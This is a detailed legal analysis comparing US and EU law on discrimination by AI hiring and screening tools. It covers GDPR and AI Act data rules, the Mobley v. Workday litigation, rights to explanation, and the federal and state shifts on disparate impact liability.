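All five steps require someone to know which applicants belong to which group. In the EU, the main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), governs the use of this information. Sex and age are ordinary personal data, which an employer may process if it has one of the usual legal grounds. Article 9 prohibits processing "special categories" of data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies.

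In 2022, in a Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests, the CJEU held that the stricter rules in Article 9 of the GDPR also cover data from which someone can deduce sensitive facts. An auditor who estimates ethnicity from surnames for an employer is therefore probably processing data on ethnic origin under Article 9.

The exceptions include explicit consent, obligations under employment law, and a substantial public interest recognised in EU or national law. A voluntary survey would naturally rely on consent, but consent must be freely given, and an applicant may fear that refusing will count against her. Many people will also decline, leaving the auditor with the kind of missing data that weakened the New York audits.

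The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July 2026, created another route by adding Article 4a to the AI Act. The article, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*, lets providers of high-risk systems process special categories of data "exceptionally", to the extent strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A provider is a company that develops a system, and the Act classes tools for filtering and evaluating job applicants as high-risk. The provider must protect applicants' rights and show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough.

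Under that condition, a vendor has a much better case for using sensitive data to calculate the pass rates of real Roma applicants than to test whether a language model reacts to foreign names. It can test the model's reaction by putting foreign names on invented CVs, without using any real applicant's ethnicity, but it can't calculate real applicants' pass rates that way.

Employers that only use a tool are "deployers" under the Act. The European Commission's proposal would have let deployers as well as providers of all AI systems process such data, with safeguards, according to the Council of the European Union. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities responded by asking legislators to keep the scope narrow and the processing strictly necessary. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* describes the amendments that took effect on 27 July and lists the wider legal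 basis among the changes that directly affect both providers and deployers.

The same amendments postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A vendor may therefore use the new permission before the Act requires it to look for bias.

Article 4a applies in addition to the GDPR and concerns only the use of data. A vendor that has lawfully recorded applicants' ethnic origin may measure a gap between groups and look for its cause. If the vendor then lowers the cut-off for one ethnic group, a rejected applicant from another group can still sue for direct discrimination, and the vendor's client would have to rely on a positive action rule in its defence.

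## Who is liable, and how can a rejected applicant prove a claim?

A rejected applicant may have a complaint against both the employer that advertised the job and the vendor whose screening tool scored her. US and EU law both hold the employer responsible for how it selects people, even if it bought the tool. The vendor's liability is less settled, and in the United States it depends largely on *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California that began in 2023. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate.

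### Is the vendor an "agent"?

Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40, sued the software vendor Workday, whose platform he blames for more than 100 job rejections. Chang (2026) points out in *Algorithm as Agent* that his complaint named no employer. Suing the employers would have meant more than 100 disputes, each about one rejection, whereas a suit against the vendor could cover them all.

Title VII and the statutes on age and disability regulate employers and employment agencies, and Workday said it was neither. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it, according to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* On 12 July 2024, she allowed part of the amended complaint to go ahead.

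All three statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that a company becomes such an agent when an employer delegates a traditional employer function to it, such as rejecting applicants. Appeals courts elsewhere had already applied this rule to outside administrators of employee benefits. They based their decisions on which function the employer delegated, so it made no difference that Workday used software instead of people.

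Most software companies are not agents under this test. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and deletes everyone over 40, the company that makes the spreadsheet software took no part in the decision. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools do take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. He cited Workday's website, which advertised "automatically dispositioning" candidates, and a rejection he received at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

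Workday replied that the word "agent" makes employers liable for their agents but doesn't make the agents liable. It relied on a 1993 case in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, held that individual supervisors are not personally liable. Lin held that Workday had raised this argument too late. She also rejected it on the merits, because a large company doesn't need the protection the Ninth Circuit gave to individuals.

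Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, without the knowledge of the employers that use it. The lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about this to discriminate intentionally. If the vendor could not be liable as an agent, it seemed that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

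Lin rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency, because an agency finds workers for employers, and Mobley had found the vacancies himself. She also rejected his claim of intentional discrimination, since he had alleged at most that Workday knew its tools had unequal effects. He could revive that claim if he later found evidence of intent.

The disparate impact claims survived, but a judge at this stage assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Lin compared Mobley's rejections to a single employer rejecting 100 qualified applicants like him. Those rejections may be enough to start a case, but they would not be enough to prove disparate impact. If every qualified applicant had a 2% chance of getting each job, about 13% of people who applied for 100 jobs would get none (0.98¹⁰⁰), whatever their race or age.

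A harder objection to the ruling is that, under the common law, an agent acts subject to the control of the person it works for, and an employer can't inspect or direct the inner workings of a vendor's model. Chang answers that a right to control is enough, even if the employer seldom uses it. Workday's customers can switch off features, audit the results, overrule them or cancel the contract.

This answer supports the argument that Workday is an agent, but it also supports Workday's claim that its customers make the decisions. The plaintiffs have to show both that employers keep enough control for Workday to be acting on their behalf and that Workday's tools still have a real influence on which applicants advance.

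Chang also argues that the agent theory can survive without the EEOC's support, because it rests on the words of the statute and the common law. The EEOC backed Mobley in 2024, citing guidance it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The Ninth Circuit has not yet ruled on whether a vendor can be an agent.

### One policy or thousands of decisions?

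Mobley next asked the court to let him invite other older applicants to join the case. Claims under the age statute follow the procedure of a federal wage law, which requires each person to opt in to a "collective". Judges in California usually review a collective in two stages. They first ask only whether the plaintiff has plausibly alleged that the members are "similarly situated", and if so, potential members receive notice. After the two sides exchange evidence, the defendant can ask the judge to break up the collective.

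Lin approved the first stage on 16 May 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) defines the collective as people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations". Applicants were denied a recommendation if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application without recommending them, and either the employer received this result or Workday rejected them automatically.

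Lin reasoned that the AI recommendation system was a "unified policy" that applied to every member, so the answer to whether it disadvantages people over 40 would help either all members or none.

Workday said the collective had no members because Workday doesn't recommend anyone. But its Candidate Skills Match feature compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin thought someone rated "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation.

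The company also objected that employers choose whether to use the AI features, and that many applicants were unqualified for the jobs they wanted. Lin answered that the definition excludes anyone the AI did not assess. An unqualified applicant can still ask a court to stop a practice that makes her compete on unequal terms, although she may not be able to claim damages.

Workday also objected that the effect of its tools could differ from one employer to the next. Lin replied that a policy can have a net effect even if some parts of an organisation show none. That is true, but it may be harder to defend as an answer here, because Workday's customers fill very different jobs and pooled figures can mislead, as in the earlier example of two jobs. To compare applicants within each vacancy instead, the plaintiffs need detailed data from hundreds of employers.

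Workday said that 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its software in this period. The collective must be much smaller, because people often apply many times and the figure includes applications that no AI feature assessed. In July 2025 Lin added to the collective applicants assessed by features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought in 2024. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to Wiggins Childs (2026), one of the plaintiffs' law firms, and more than 15,000 did.

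### Older applicants and California law

Two federal appeals courts, each sitting as a full court, have held that applicants can't use the age statute's disparate impact clause because the clause mentions only employees. In *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds* (2016), the Eleventh Circuit rejected an older applicant's claim against a tobacco company that had told recruiters to avoid people with eight to ten years in sales. In *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019), the Seventh Circuit rejected the claim of a 58-year-old lawyer who had applied for a job limited to people with no more than seven years' experience.

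On 6 March 2026, Lin declined to follow them. According to HR Dive, Workday argued that Congress had tried and failed to extend the statute to applicants. It also argued that a 2017 California ruling in favour of applicants was no longer valid after *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to federal agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Lin replied that the Supreme Court had rejected similar arguments based on failed bills, and that the 2017 ruling had not depended on deference. Courts may still find an agency's view persuasive, and the EEOC has long held that applicants can sue. Bussing called Workday's arguments "sketchy", which is too harsh given that two full appeals courts had reached the same conclusion.

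Workday asked to appeal immediately, but Lin refused in July 2026, reasoning that an appeal would not end the case sooner, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). For now, a federal judge in Chicago would have to dismiss the kind of claim that Lin allows in San Francisco.

On 22 June 2026, Lin also allowed claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. The plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, and Lin held that this was a sufficient connection to the state, even for applicants who live elsewhere. Maatman and colleagues explain that Lin relied on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), in which California's highest court held that an employer's agent can be directly liable for what it does on the employer's behalf. The plaintiffs could therefore pursue Workday under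 state law even if the Ninth Circuit rejects their federal basis for holding it liable, though they still have to prove their allegations.

### Who has the evidence?

Discovery gives each side in an American lawsuit a powerful right to demand documents and data from the other. The plaintiffs in *Mobley* have obtained less from it than they hoped, partly because their own lawyers delayed. By January 2026 the lawyers had sent no subpoenas to Workday's customers, although they had received a customer list three months earlier. In the *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Lin wrote that they seemed to have been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months.

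In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused two of the plaintiffs' most important requests. She ruled that Workday's bias tests were privileged because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. She also declined to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no right to obtain it on demand. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for that data. Beeler encouraged the two sides to work out a solution.

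Maatman and colleagues advise companies to put their lawyers in charge of bias testing so that legal privilege keeps the results secret. Privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so plaintiffs who obtain the applicants' records from employers can run their own tests. A company that keeps its tests secret will generally be unable to use them in court to show that its tool is fair.

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says there is no evidence that its AI assessed the overwhelming majority of the people who joined. It also denies having a single system. Two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and each customer decides which to use and how. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software.

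Workday added that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. That is a serious gap in an age discrimination case. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for ages, but the plaintiffs would need to obtain those too.

The plaintiffs also want to bring a class action on race and other grounds (BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins its motion on the age collective, the people who joined the collective would have to pursue their claims individually, which few could afford.

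### Consumer reports

The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in a California state court in January 2026, do not need to prove discrimination because they are suing under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 and a similar California law. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik allege that the vendor Eightfold gathered information about applicants from outside sources without their knowledge and ranked them by their "likelihood of success".

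The federal Act regulates companies that regularly assemble or evaluate information about people, including information unrelated to credit, and supply reports on them to others, including employers. An employer that wants such a report must tell the applicant in writing and get her permission. Before rejecting her because of the report, it must give her a copy and a description of her rights, and she can then dispute any errors. If the plaintiffs win, an applicant could learn that a score exists in time to challenge it.

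Eightfold says that it uses only data that applicants share or its customers provide, and that it does not scrape social media. A vendor whose tool analyzes only the CV can argue that it supplies employers with software rather than consumer reports. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also excludes "risk scores or predictors" from what a reporting agency must disclose when people request their files, so applicants may have to rely on the copy of the report that the employer must give them. In 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance saying that the Act can cover hiring scores, but it withdrew that guidance in 2025.

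A person can recover between $100 and $1,000 for a wilful violation without proving any loss. These small awards could add up to a large liability for a vendor that has scored millions of applicants.

### Proof in the EU

The EU equality directives make discrimination easier to prove than the US *McDonnell Douglas* test does. Once an applicant establishes "facts from which it may be presumed" that discrimination occurred, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate. Under *McDonnell Douglas*, the burden of persuasion stays with the applicant, so she loses if the evidence is evenly balanced at the end, whereas in the EU she would win.

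In *Feryn*, the garage-door case, the director's statement to the press about immigrants was enough to create a presumption of discrimination. The company could have rebutted it by showing that its hiring did not match the statement. An employer's instruction to a language model to prefer "digital natives" might create a similar presumption about age. But employers don't usually publish their instructions to software, so a rejected applicant may not know about them.

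In *Danfoss*, the case about Danish pay supplements, the court held that if a pay system lacks transparency and women earn less on average across a fairly large group, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. The same reasoning suits an opaque selection model with unequal pass rates, but it doesn't help an applicant who can't obtain those rates.

Galina Meister faced this difficulty in a case that didn't involve hiring software. She was born in Russia in 1961 and held a Russian degree in systems engineering, which a German authority had recognised as equivalent to a German one. She applied for a job as a software developer at a German company, which rejected her without an interview. The company then advertised the job again and rejected her again. She suspected discrimination by sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked to see the file of whoever got the job.

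In *Meister* (2012), the CJEU held that the directives do not entitle a rejected applicant to be told whether the employer hired someone else. But a national court may treat a refusal to give any information as one of the facts that create a presumption of discrimination. It could also consider that the company did not dispute Meister's qualifications and had twice declined to interview her. She still lost in Germany's Federal Labour Court in 2013. A refusal to explain a score is therefore useful alongside other evidence, such as a repeated name-swap test, but is unlikely to win a case by itself.

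### Can she sue the vendor in the EU?

The directives could cover a vendor because they apply to "all persons" and don't specify who must commit the discrimination. But each Member State decides whom a claimant can sue, and some protect applicants only against discrimination by the employer. In 2014, Germany's Federal Labour Court held that a recruitment agency did not owe a rejected applicant compensation under the country's equality statute, because only the employer owes it. The court had held in 2004 that an employer is responsible for a discriminatory advertisement written by a job agency. So in Germany an applicant would sue the retail chain, which could try to recover its losses from the vendor under their contract.

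Other EU laws do little to fill this gap. The new Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, but it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not discrimination. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned its proposed directive on AI liability, which would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

### What data protection law adds

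An applicant in the EU can ask for information before suing. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles her to a copy of the personal data a company holds about her. If the company made an automated decision covered by Article 22, it must also give her "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. The preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. A company may make such decisions only if the person explicitly consents, a contract requires it, or a law authorises it. Even with consent, the applicant can insist that a human look at her case.

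In *SCHUFA* (2023), the CJEU weakened an easy argument for employers, that the tool only produced a score and a recruiter made the decision. A woman was refused a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave the lender a poor score for her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it worked, but not which facts it had used or how it had weighted them. It said its clients made the decisions.

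The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise she could not have obtained an explanation, because the lender did not know how the agency had calculated the score and the agency claimed it had made no decision. This reasoning fits well with a screening tool that determines whose CV a recruiter reads. The experiment in which people followed biased recommendations up to 90% of the time would help an applicant show that recruiters draw strongly on such scores.

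Hiring vendors are not in quite the same position as SCHUFA, which was a "controller" under the GDPR because it used its own data for its own business. A vendor that scores applicants only on an employer's instructions is usually a "processor", so the applicant has to send her request to the employer. The employer can't avoid its obligations by saying that it doesn't understand the tool.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled how much the company must explain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because an automated check found her not creditworthy. The CJEU held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles that the credit company had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the details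 are a trade secret, it must show them to a court or data protection authority, which decides what the person affected may see.

Such an explanation could be very useful to an applicant. Suppose the retail chain's model scores a woman with a career break at 0.17, and the cut-off is 0.20. From the explanation, she would learn that she would have scored 0.24 without the break and passed. She still wouldn't know how many women the tool rejected, because the GDPR gives her access only to her own data. But in the EU she can challenge a rule that is liable to disadvantage women even if she doesn't have the chain's figures, and national statistics on who takes career breaks might be enough evidence.

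With a model of several hundred inputs, the answer may be much less clear, because changing any single input might not alter the result, while changing five together would. The company also chooses which changes to describe, and it has little reason to start with the one that looks most like discrimination.

### What the AI Act will add

The AI Act classifies tools that target job advertisements or screen applicants as high-risk. Providers must assess risks, check their training data for bias, keep technical documentation and design the tool so that people can oversee it. An employer that uses one must assign competent people to supervise it, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the tool. Such a notice would help applicants like Mobley, who often have to guess whether software assessed them.

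Article 86 adds a right to an explanation. If an employer bases a decision on a high-risk tool, and the decision significantly affects an applicant in a way she thinks harms her fundamental rights, the employer must explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the right applies even if a person took a real part in the decision. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

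These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendments of July 2026 postponed them for recruitment tools to 2 December 2027. Tools already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Article 86's start date is less clear, because the article is in a different chapter from the postponed duties. An applicant could argue that it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a recruitment tool as high-risk are among those postponed, so employers have a good counterargument until December 2027.

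Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has prohibited AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission's guidelines extend this ban to recruitment. So a vendor can't lawfully sell a video interview tool in the EU if it rates candidates' enthusiasm from their faces.

### One applicant in two legal systems

Suppose the woman with the career break could bring her claim in either Los Angeles or Berlin:

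| | Los Angeles | Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| Whom can she sue? | The employer, and the vendor if Lin's view of "agent" holds | The employer |
| What can she find out before suing? | Very little, unless the score counts as a consumer report | Her own data and, if the score largely decided the matter, the main reasons for it |
| What can she find out during the case? | Potentially every applicant's results, but not privileged tests | Much less, because German courts order parties to disclose documents only in limited circumstances |
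| What must she prove? | That the tool caused a disparity between women and men | Facts that suggest discrimination, which the employer must then disprove |
| What can she win under federal or EU-based law? | For disparate impact, lost pay and possibly the job, but no damages for distress | Compensation, up to three months' pay if she would not have got the job anyway |

A rejected applicant in Berlin will often learn why the tool rejected her, but she has little chance of learning how it treated the other applicants. In Los Angeles, she might eventually find that out if lawyers are willing to spend years on the case, even though her own claim is worth little.

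A rejected applicant can also lose her claim by missing a deadline. In the US, she generally has 180 or 300 days after the rejection to file a charge with the EEOC, depending on the state. In Germany, she normally has two months from the rejection to claim compensation in writing, although the period does not start until she knows of the discrimination. A company has one month to answer a request under the GDPR and can take two more if the request is complex. If she waits for the full explanation before claiming, the employer may argue that she knew enough to claim earlier and missed the deadline.

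## Is disparate impact still enforced in the United States?

Disparate impact is still illegal under Title VII, but the federal agencies that used to enforce the ban have largely stopped. Congress has not changed the provisions it enacted in 1991, so an applicant can still make the same claim. However, she has to do it without the federal government's help, or rely on state law.

### How federal enforcement stopped

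In January 2025, the EEOC removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website, including a 2023 document warning employers that they could be liable for a tool's disparate impact even if a vendor had designed it.

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The order directed agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, and the Attorney General and the EEOC's chair to review those already open. It did not change Title VII, because a president can influence what agencies enforce but can't amend a statute.

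In September 2025, the EEOC told its staff to close charges based only on disparate impact. On 4 June 2026, it issued a national enforcement plan that formally prioritises intentional discrimination, according to the National Law Review. Bloomberg Government reports that the Justice Department has also dropped the theory. In December 2025, the department ended disparate impact liability under its rules for programmes that receive federal money, according to CBS News.

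In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) gives an example of how the EEOC used to enforce the law. In 2021, while she chaired the Commission, a trucking company agreed to pay $500,000 to settle a claim that it had rejected women as drivers because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test related to the job, and many of the women had already done such work successfully.

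### The Uniform Guidelines

The EEOC also wants to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines of 1978. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the Commission scheduled the withdrawal of the validation framework for November 2026, effective January 2027, without inviting public comment. Withdrawing the record-keeping rules requires public comment first. By October the proposed rescission had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. No news report of its publication had appeared by early December.

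The Guidelines have lost most of their influence in Washington, whatever their formal status. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for the federal government's own hiring, has removed references to them from its regulations. The change took effect on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. Federal agencies must still use job-related methods to select people.

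Withdrawing the Guidelines leaves in place an employer's duty to justify a practice with a disparate impact, but removes the official explanation of how to do so, which courts had long accepted. According to the National Law Review, it is unclear whether judges will keep following the Guidelines' principles. They probably will to a large extent, because the Supreme Court rejected a poor validation study in *Albemarle* three years before the Guidelines existed.

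The record-keeping changes may harm applicants more. The Guidelines direct employers to keep records that show how a selection procedure affects people by race, sex and ethnicity. In July 2026, the EEOC also moved to end the workforce reports that tens of thousands of private employers have had to file every year, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). If an employer never records who passed, applicants will find it much harder to show that a selection tool passed too few women.

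In October, the Commission also voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on criminal records, according to *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026). An employer whose software rejects everyone with a conviction can still face a disparate impact claim, but no longer has the EEOC's advice on how to avoid one.

### The Justice Department's argument

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, set out the legal case for these changes in an opinion of 9 June 2026. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, had asked whether disparate impact under Title VII, as the Commission interpreted it, was constitutional, and the office answered that it was not.

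The Office starts from the constitutional right to equal protection, which restricts the government's power to treat people differently by race but doesn't guarantee equal results. The government also may not push others to discriminate on its behalf, and the Office argues that disparate impact liability does this. Nearly every job requirement favours some group, so an employer that fears a lawsuit has a reason to watch the racial balance of its results and change any practice that skews it. The Office's main example is New Haven, whose decision to discard its firefighters' exam results led to *Ricci*.

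The *Ricci* majority ruled under Title VII and left the constitutional question open. Justice Scalia, in a solo concurrence, wrote that the Court had merely postponed "the evil day" when it would have to answer that question. He suggested that disparate impact might survive as "an evidentiary tool" for exposing employers' hidden intentional discrimination. The Office has adopted that suggestion as its interpretation of the statute.

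The Office wants Title VII to follow the rule that the Supreme Court adopted for Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026). The case concerned a congressional district that Louisiana had drawn so that a racial minority formed the majority of voters. Section 2 forbids certain discriminatory results, and courts had interpreted it broadly for decades. The Court held that Section 2 creates liability only where the circumstances support a "strong inference" of intentional discrimination.

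The comparison is strained because Louisiana had sorted voters by race, whereas an employer that drops a useless requirement does not sort anyone by race. The Court also had room to reinterpret section 2, whose terms the Office itself describes as vague, but in 1991 Congress spelled out in Title VII what each side has to prove. The constitutional argument is mainly about race. Courts review government distinctions by sex less strictly than distinctions by race, so the argument is weaker when a woman challenges a tool's effect on women, although the Office applies its conclusion to all of Title VII.

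### Three limits on liability

The Office would limit disparate impact claims in three ways, and it considers all three necessary to keep Title VII constitutional.

The biggest change concerns business necessity. The Office presumes that common requirements, such as aptitude tests, high school diplomas, SAT scores and background checks, are job related. An employer would be liable only for practices with "no plausible job-relatedness". But Duke Power required diplomas and aptitude tests, and it lost in *Griggs* because it had no evidence that they related to the job. The Office replies that, given Duke Power's record of segregation, there was a serious risk of intentional discrimination. That is a fair reading of the history, but the Court did not base its decision on it. The presumption also reverses the statute, which requires the employer to "demonstrate" that its practice is job related.

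The retail chain's first model rejects people with career breaks, even though the breaks had no bearing on ability. Under the ordinary rule, the chain has to prove a link to the job and can't. Under the Office's rule, it could offer the plausible explanation that people who have been away from work may have lost touch with retailing, and it wouldn't have to check whether this is true.

The Office's limit on causation is closer to existing law. An applicant would have to show that a particular practice caused the gap, as Title VII already requires, and would have to provide supporting facts at the start of the case. That is difficult for someone rejected by software, because she usually can't get the tool's data until a judge lets her case go ahead.

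The last limit would require the applicant to prove that another practice would reduce the disparity and serve the employer equally well, taking account of cost. She would lose if the alternative's cost or effectiveness were reasonably debatable. Under the statute, she wins if the employer fails to prove business necessity *or* refuses a suitable alternative, but the Office would in effect require both.

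Even under this version, an employer could be liable for keeping model A after learning that model B is equally accurate and has a smaller gap. The Office reasons that an employer that refuses an alternative with no drawbacks may well want the disparity. But it also says that neutral steps are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter racial balance. If the gap were between Black and white applicants, an employer could be accused of discrimination whether it kept model A or switched to model B. The Office doesn't explain how an employer could avoid both accusations.

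### Validation and age

The Office also objects that the Guidelines' validation rules made the employer find the cause of a disparity, which is the claimant's job under the statute, and then prove through a technical study that its procedure worked. It quotes a law professor who called the requirements "incomprehensible" and mentions a popular 192-page guide to them. It argues that the expense of validation pressures employers to avoid liability by making decisions based on race instead.

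The complaint about paperwork is reasonable, but the Office cites *Albemarle* only for a remark about pretext. It doesn't discuss why the Supreme Court found the paper mill's study inadequate, and lower courts must still follow the decision.

The opinion does not extend to age. In a footnote, the Office explains that the Constitution does not treat age as a suspect classification, as it does race, so disparate impact claims about age do not raise the same problem. The opinion therefore gives Workday little help against the age claims in *Mobley*. The Office also does not discuss the Americans with Disabilities Act and its screen-out rule.

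### The former officials' reply

On 1 July 2026, a group of former EEOC officials and other practitioners, including former chairs Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises the rebuttal's five main arguments.

The officials' best argument is about the text of Title VII. Since 1964, the statute has forbidden practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, which describes an effect, as well as the motive-based discrimination that the Office emphasizes. Congress added disparate impact to the statute by name in 1991.

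They also criticise the Office for relying on Scalia's solo concurrence while ignoring how the *Ricci* majority reconciled the two kinds of claim through its "strong basis in evidence" test. But a majority of the Court has given the Office some support. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), which allowed disparate impact claims about housing, the Court warned of "serious constitutional questions" if a statistical disparity alone created liability. That warning doesn't fit Title VII well, because an employer can always defend a practice that the job requires.

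On the burden of proof, the officials say that presuming tests to be job related contradicts both the statute and the Supreme Court's decisions. They expect the presumption to encourage employers to adopt all sorts of criteria without showing that those criteria matter to the job.

They answer the constitutional argument by saying that the Office has no evidence that disparate impact pushes employers to make decisions based on race, and that *Callais* arose in a very different setting. *Ricci* is at least one example of such a decision, but the Office gives no figures on how often they occur. Burrows adds that the law protects every racial group and both sexes, and forbids only unjustified disparities. An employer can therefore comply by choosing requirements that fit the job, without favouring anyone.

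Finally, the officials warn that the opinion would give employers wide latitude to use untested or poorly validated automated tools. They call disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers examine such tools. The example of the career-break model supports their warning. A manager who writes a job requirement usually has a reason for it, but a model can select a criterion without one, and the employer's lawyers can supply a plausible reason afterwards.

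### Whom does the opinion bind?

Lawyers differ on how far the opinion reaches within the government. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says that it binds only the EEOC, which requested it. The National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* (2026) says that it affects the executive agencies that enforce the relevant statutes. At least one other agency, the OPM, has acted on the opinion, citing it when it removed the Guidelines from its own rules.

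The opinion does not bind judges, who since *Loper Bright* have had to interpret statutes for themselves. The National Women's Law Center points to *Rise Economy v. Vought*, in which a federal court in California rejected another of the Office's opinions, on the funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, in March 2026. Employers can still make the Office's arguments in court, and Crowell & Moring expects them to.

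An employer that follows the opinion takes a risk. Section 713(b) of Title VII protects employers that rely in good faith on a written interpretation by the EEOC, but this opinion came from the Justice Department. If the EEOC formally adopted the Office's reading, an employer might be able to use this defence for what it did in good-faith reliance on that reading, even if a court later held the reading wrong. That would protect employers from private claims more than the opinion does now.

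### Suing without the EEOC

The EEOC no longer pursues disparate impact claims, but a private plaintiff must still file a charge with it before she sues under Title VII. When the EEOC closes her charge, it sends her a notice of her right to sue, and she then has 90 days to file a lawsuit.

A private plaintiff lacks several of the EEOC's advantages. The EEOC can demand an employer's records before suing, which is especially useful when the evidence is inside a vendor's software. It can also seek relief for a large group without asking a judge to certify a class, which the plaintiffs in *Mobley* must still do for their race claims.

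Arbitration agreements are another obstacle to private lawsuits. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the EEOC could sue on behalf of a man who had agreed in his job application to take any dispute to private arbitration, because the EEOC had not signed the agreement. But an applicant who has signed one usually can't take her own discrimination claim to court, and such agreements often forbid group claims. If many employers added these terms to their online application forms, few private lawsuits would replace the EEOC's.

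### What the states require

State agencies can enforce their own discrimination laws whatever the federal government does. The National Law Review notes that some states and cities are moving in the opposite direction from the federal government by requiring bias audits of hiring tools, as New York City does, and adopting their own disparate impact standards.

Illinois amended its Human Rights Act through HB 3773, which took effect on 1 January 2026. An employer may not use AI in recruitment, hiring or other employment decisions in a way that "has the effect of" subjecting employees to discrimination, and may not use zip codes as a proxy for a protected characteristic. It must also give notice that it uses AI for these purposes, but the statute does not require an audit. These clauses mention "employees" and not applicants, which raises the same question as the federal age statute about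 whether applicants are protected. But the same provision expressly covers recruitment and hiring, which would make little sense if it protected only existing employees.

Regulations on automated decision systems from California's Civil Rights Council took effect on 1 October 2025. They apply the state's existing ban on employment discrimination, including disparate impact, to software that makes or helps make decisions about applicants. They don't require testing for bias, but a court may consider whether an employer tested its tool, how good and how recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. An applicant therefore has a useful argument if the employer did nothing. An employer that keeps its tests secret under legal privilege will find it hard to benefit from them. Employers must keep the system's data for four years, so the records should still exist when an applicant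 asks for them.

New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted general rules on disparate impact in December 2025. The rules cover employment, housing and other fields, and they apply to automated hiring tools. An employer must show that a practice with a disparate impact is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest, which is much harder than showing a plausible connection with the job. Under state guidance from January 2025, an employer can be liable for a tool that another company developed.

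| | Illinois | California | New Jersey |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the rule cover? | AI used in employment decisions | Automated systems that make or assist employment decisions | Any practice with a disparate impact, automated or not |
| Must the employer give notice of the tool? | Yes | Not under these regulations | Not under these rules |
| Must it test for bias? | No | No, but testing, or its absence, counts as evidence | No, but it must be able to justify a disparity |
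| Can an applicant pursue the vendor? | The AI provision names only employers | Yes, if the vendor acts as the employer's agent | Possibly, for aiding and abetting discrimination |

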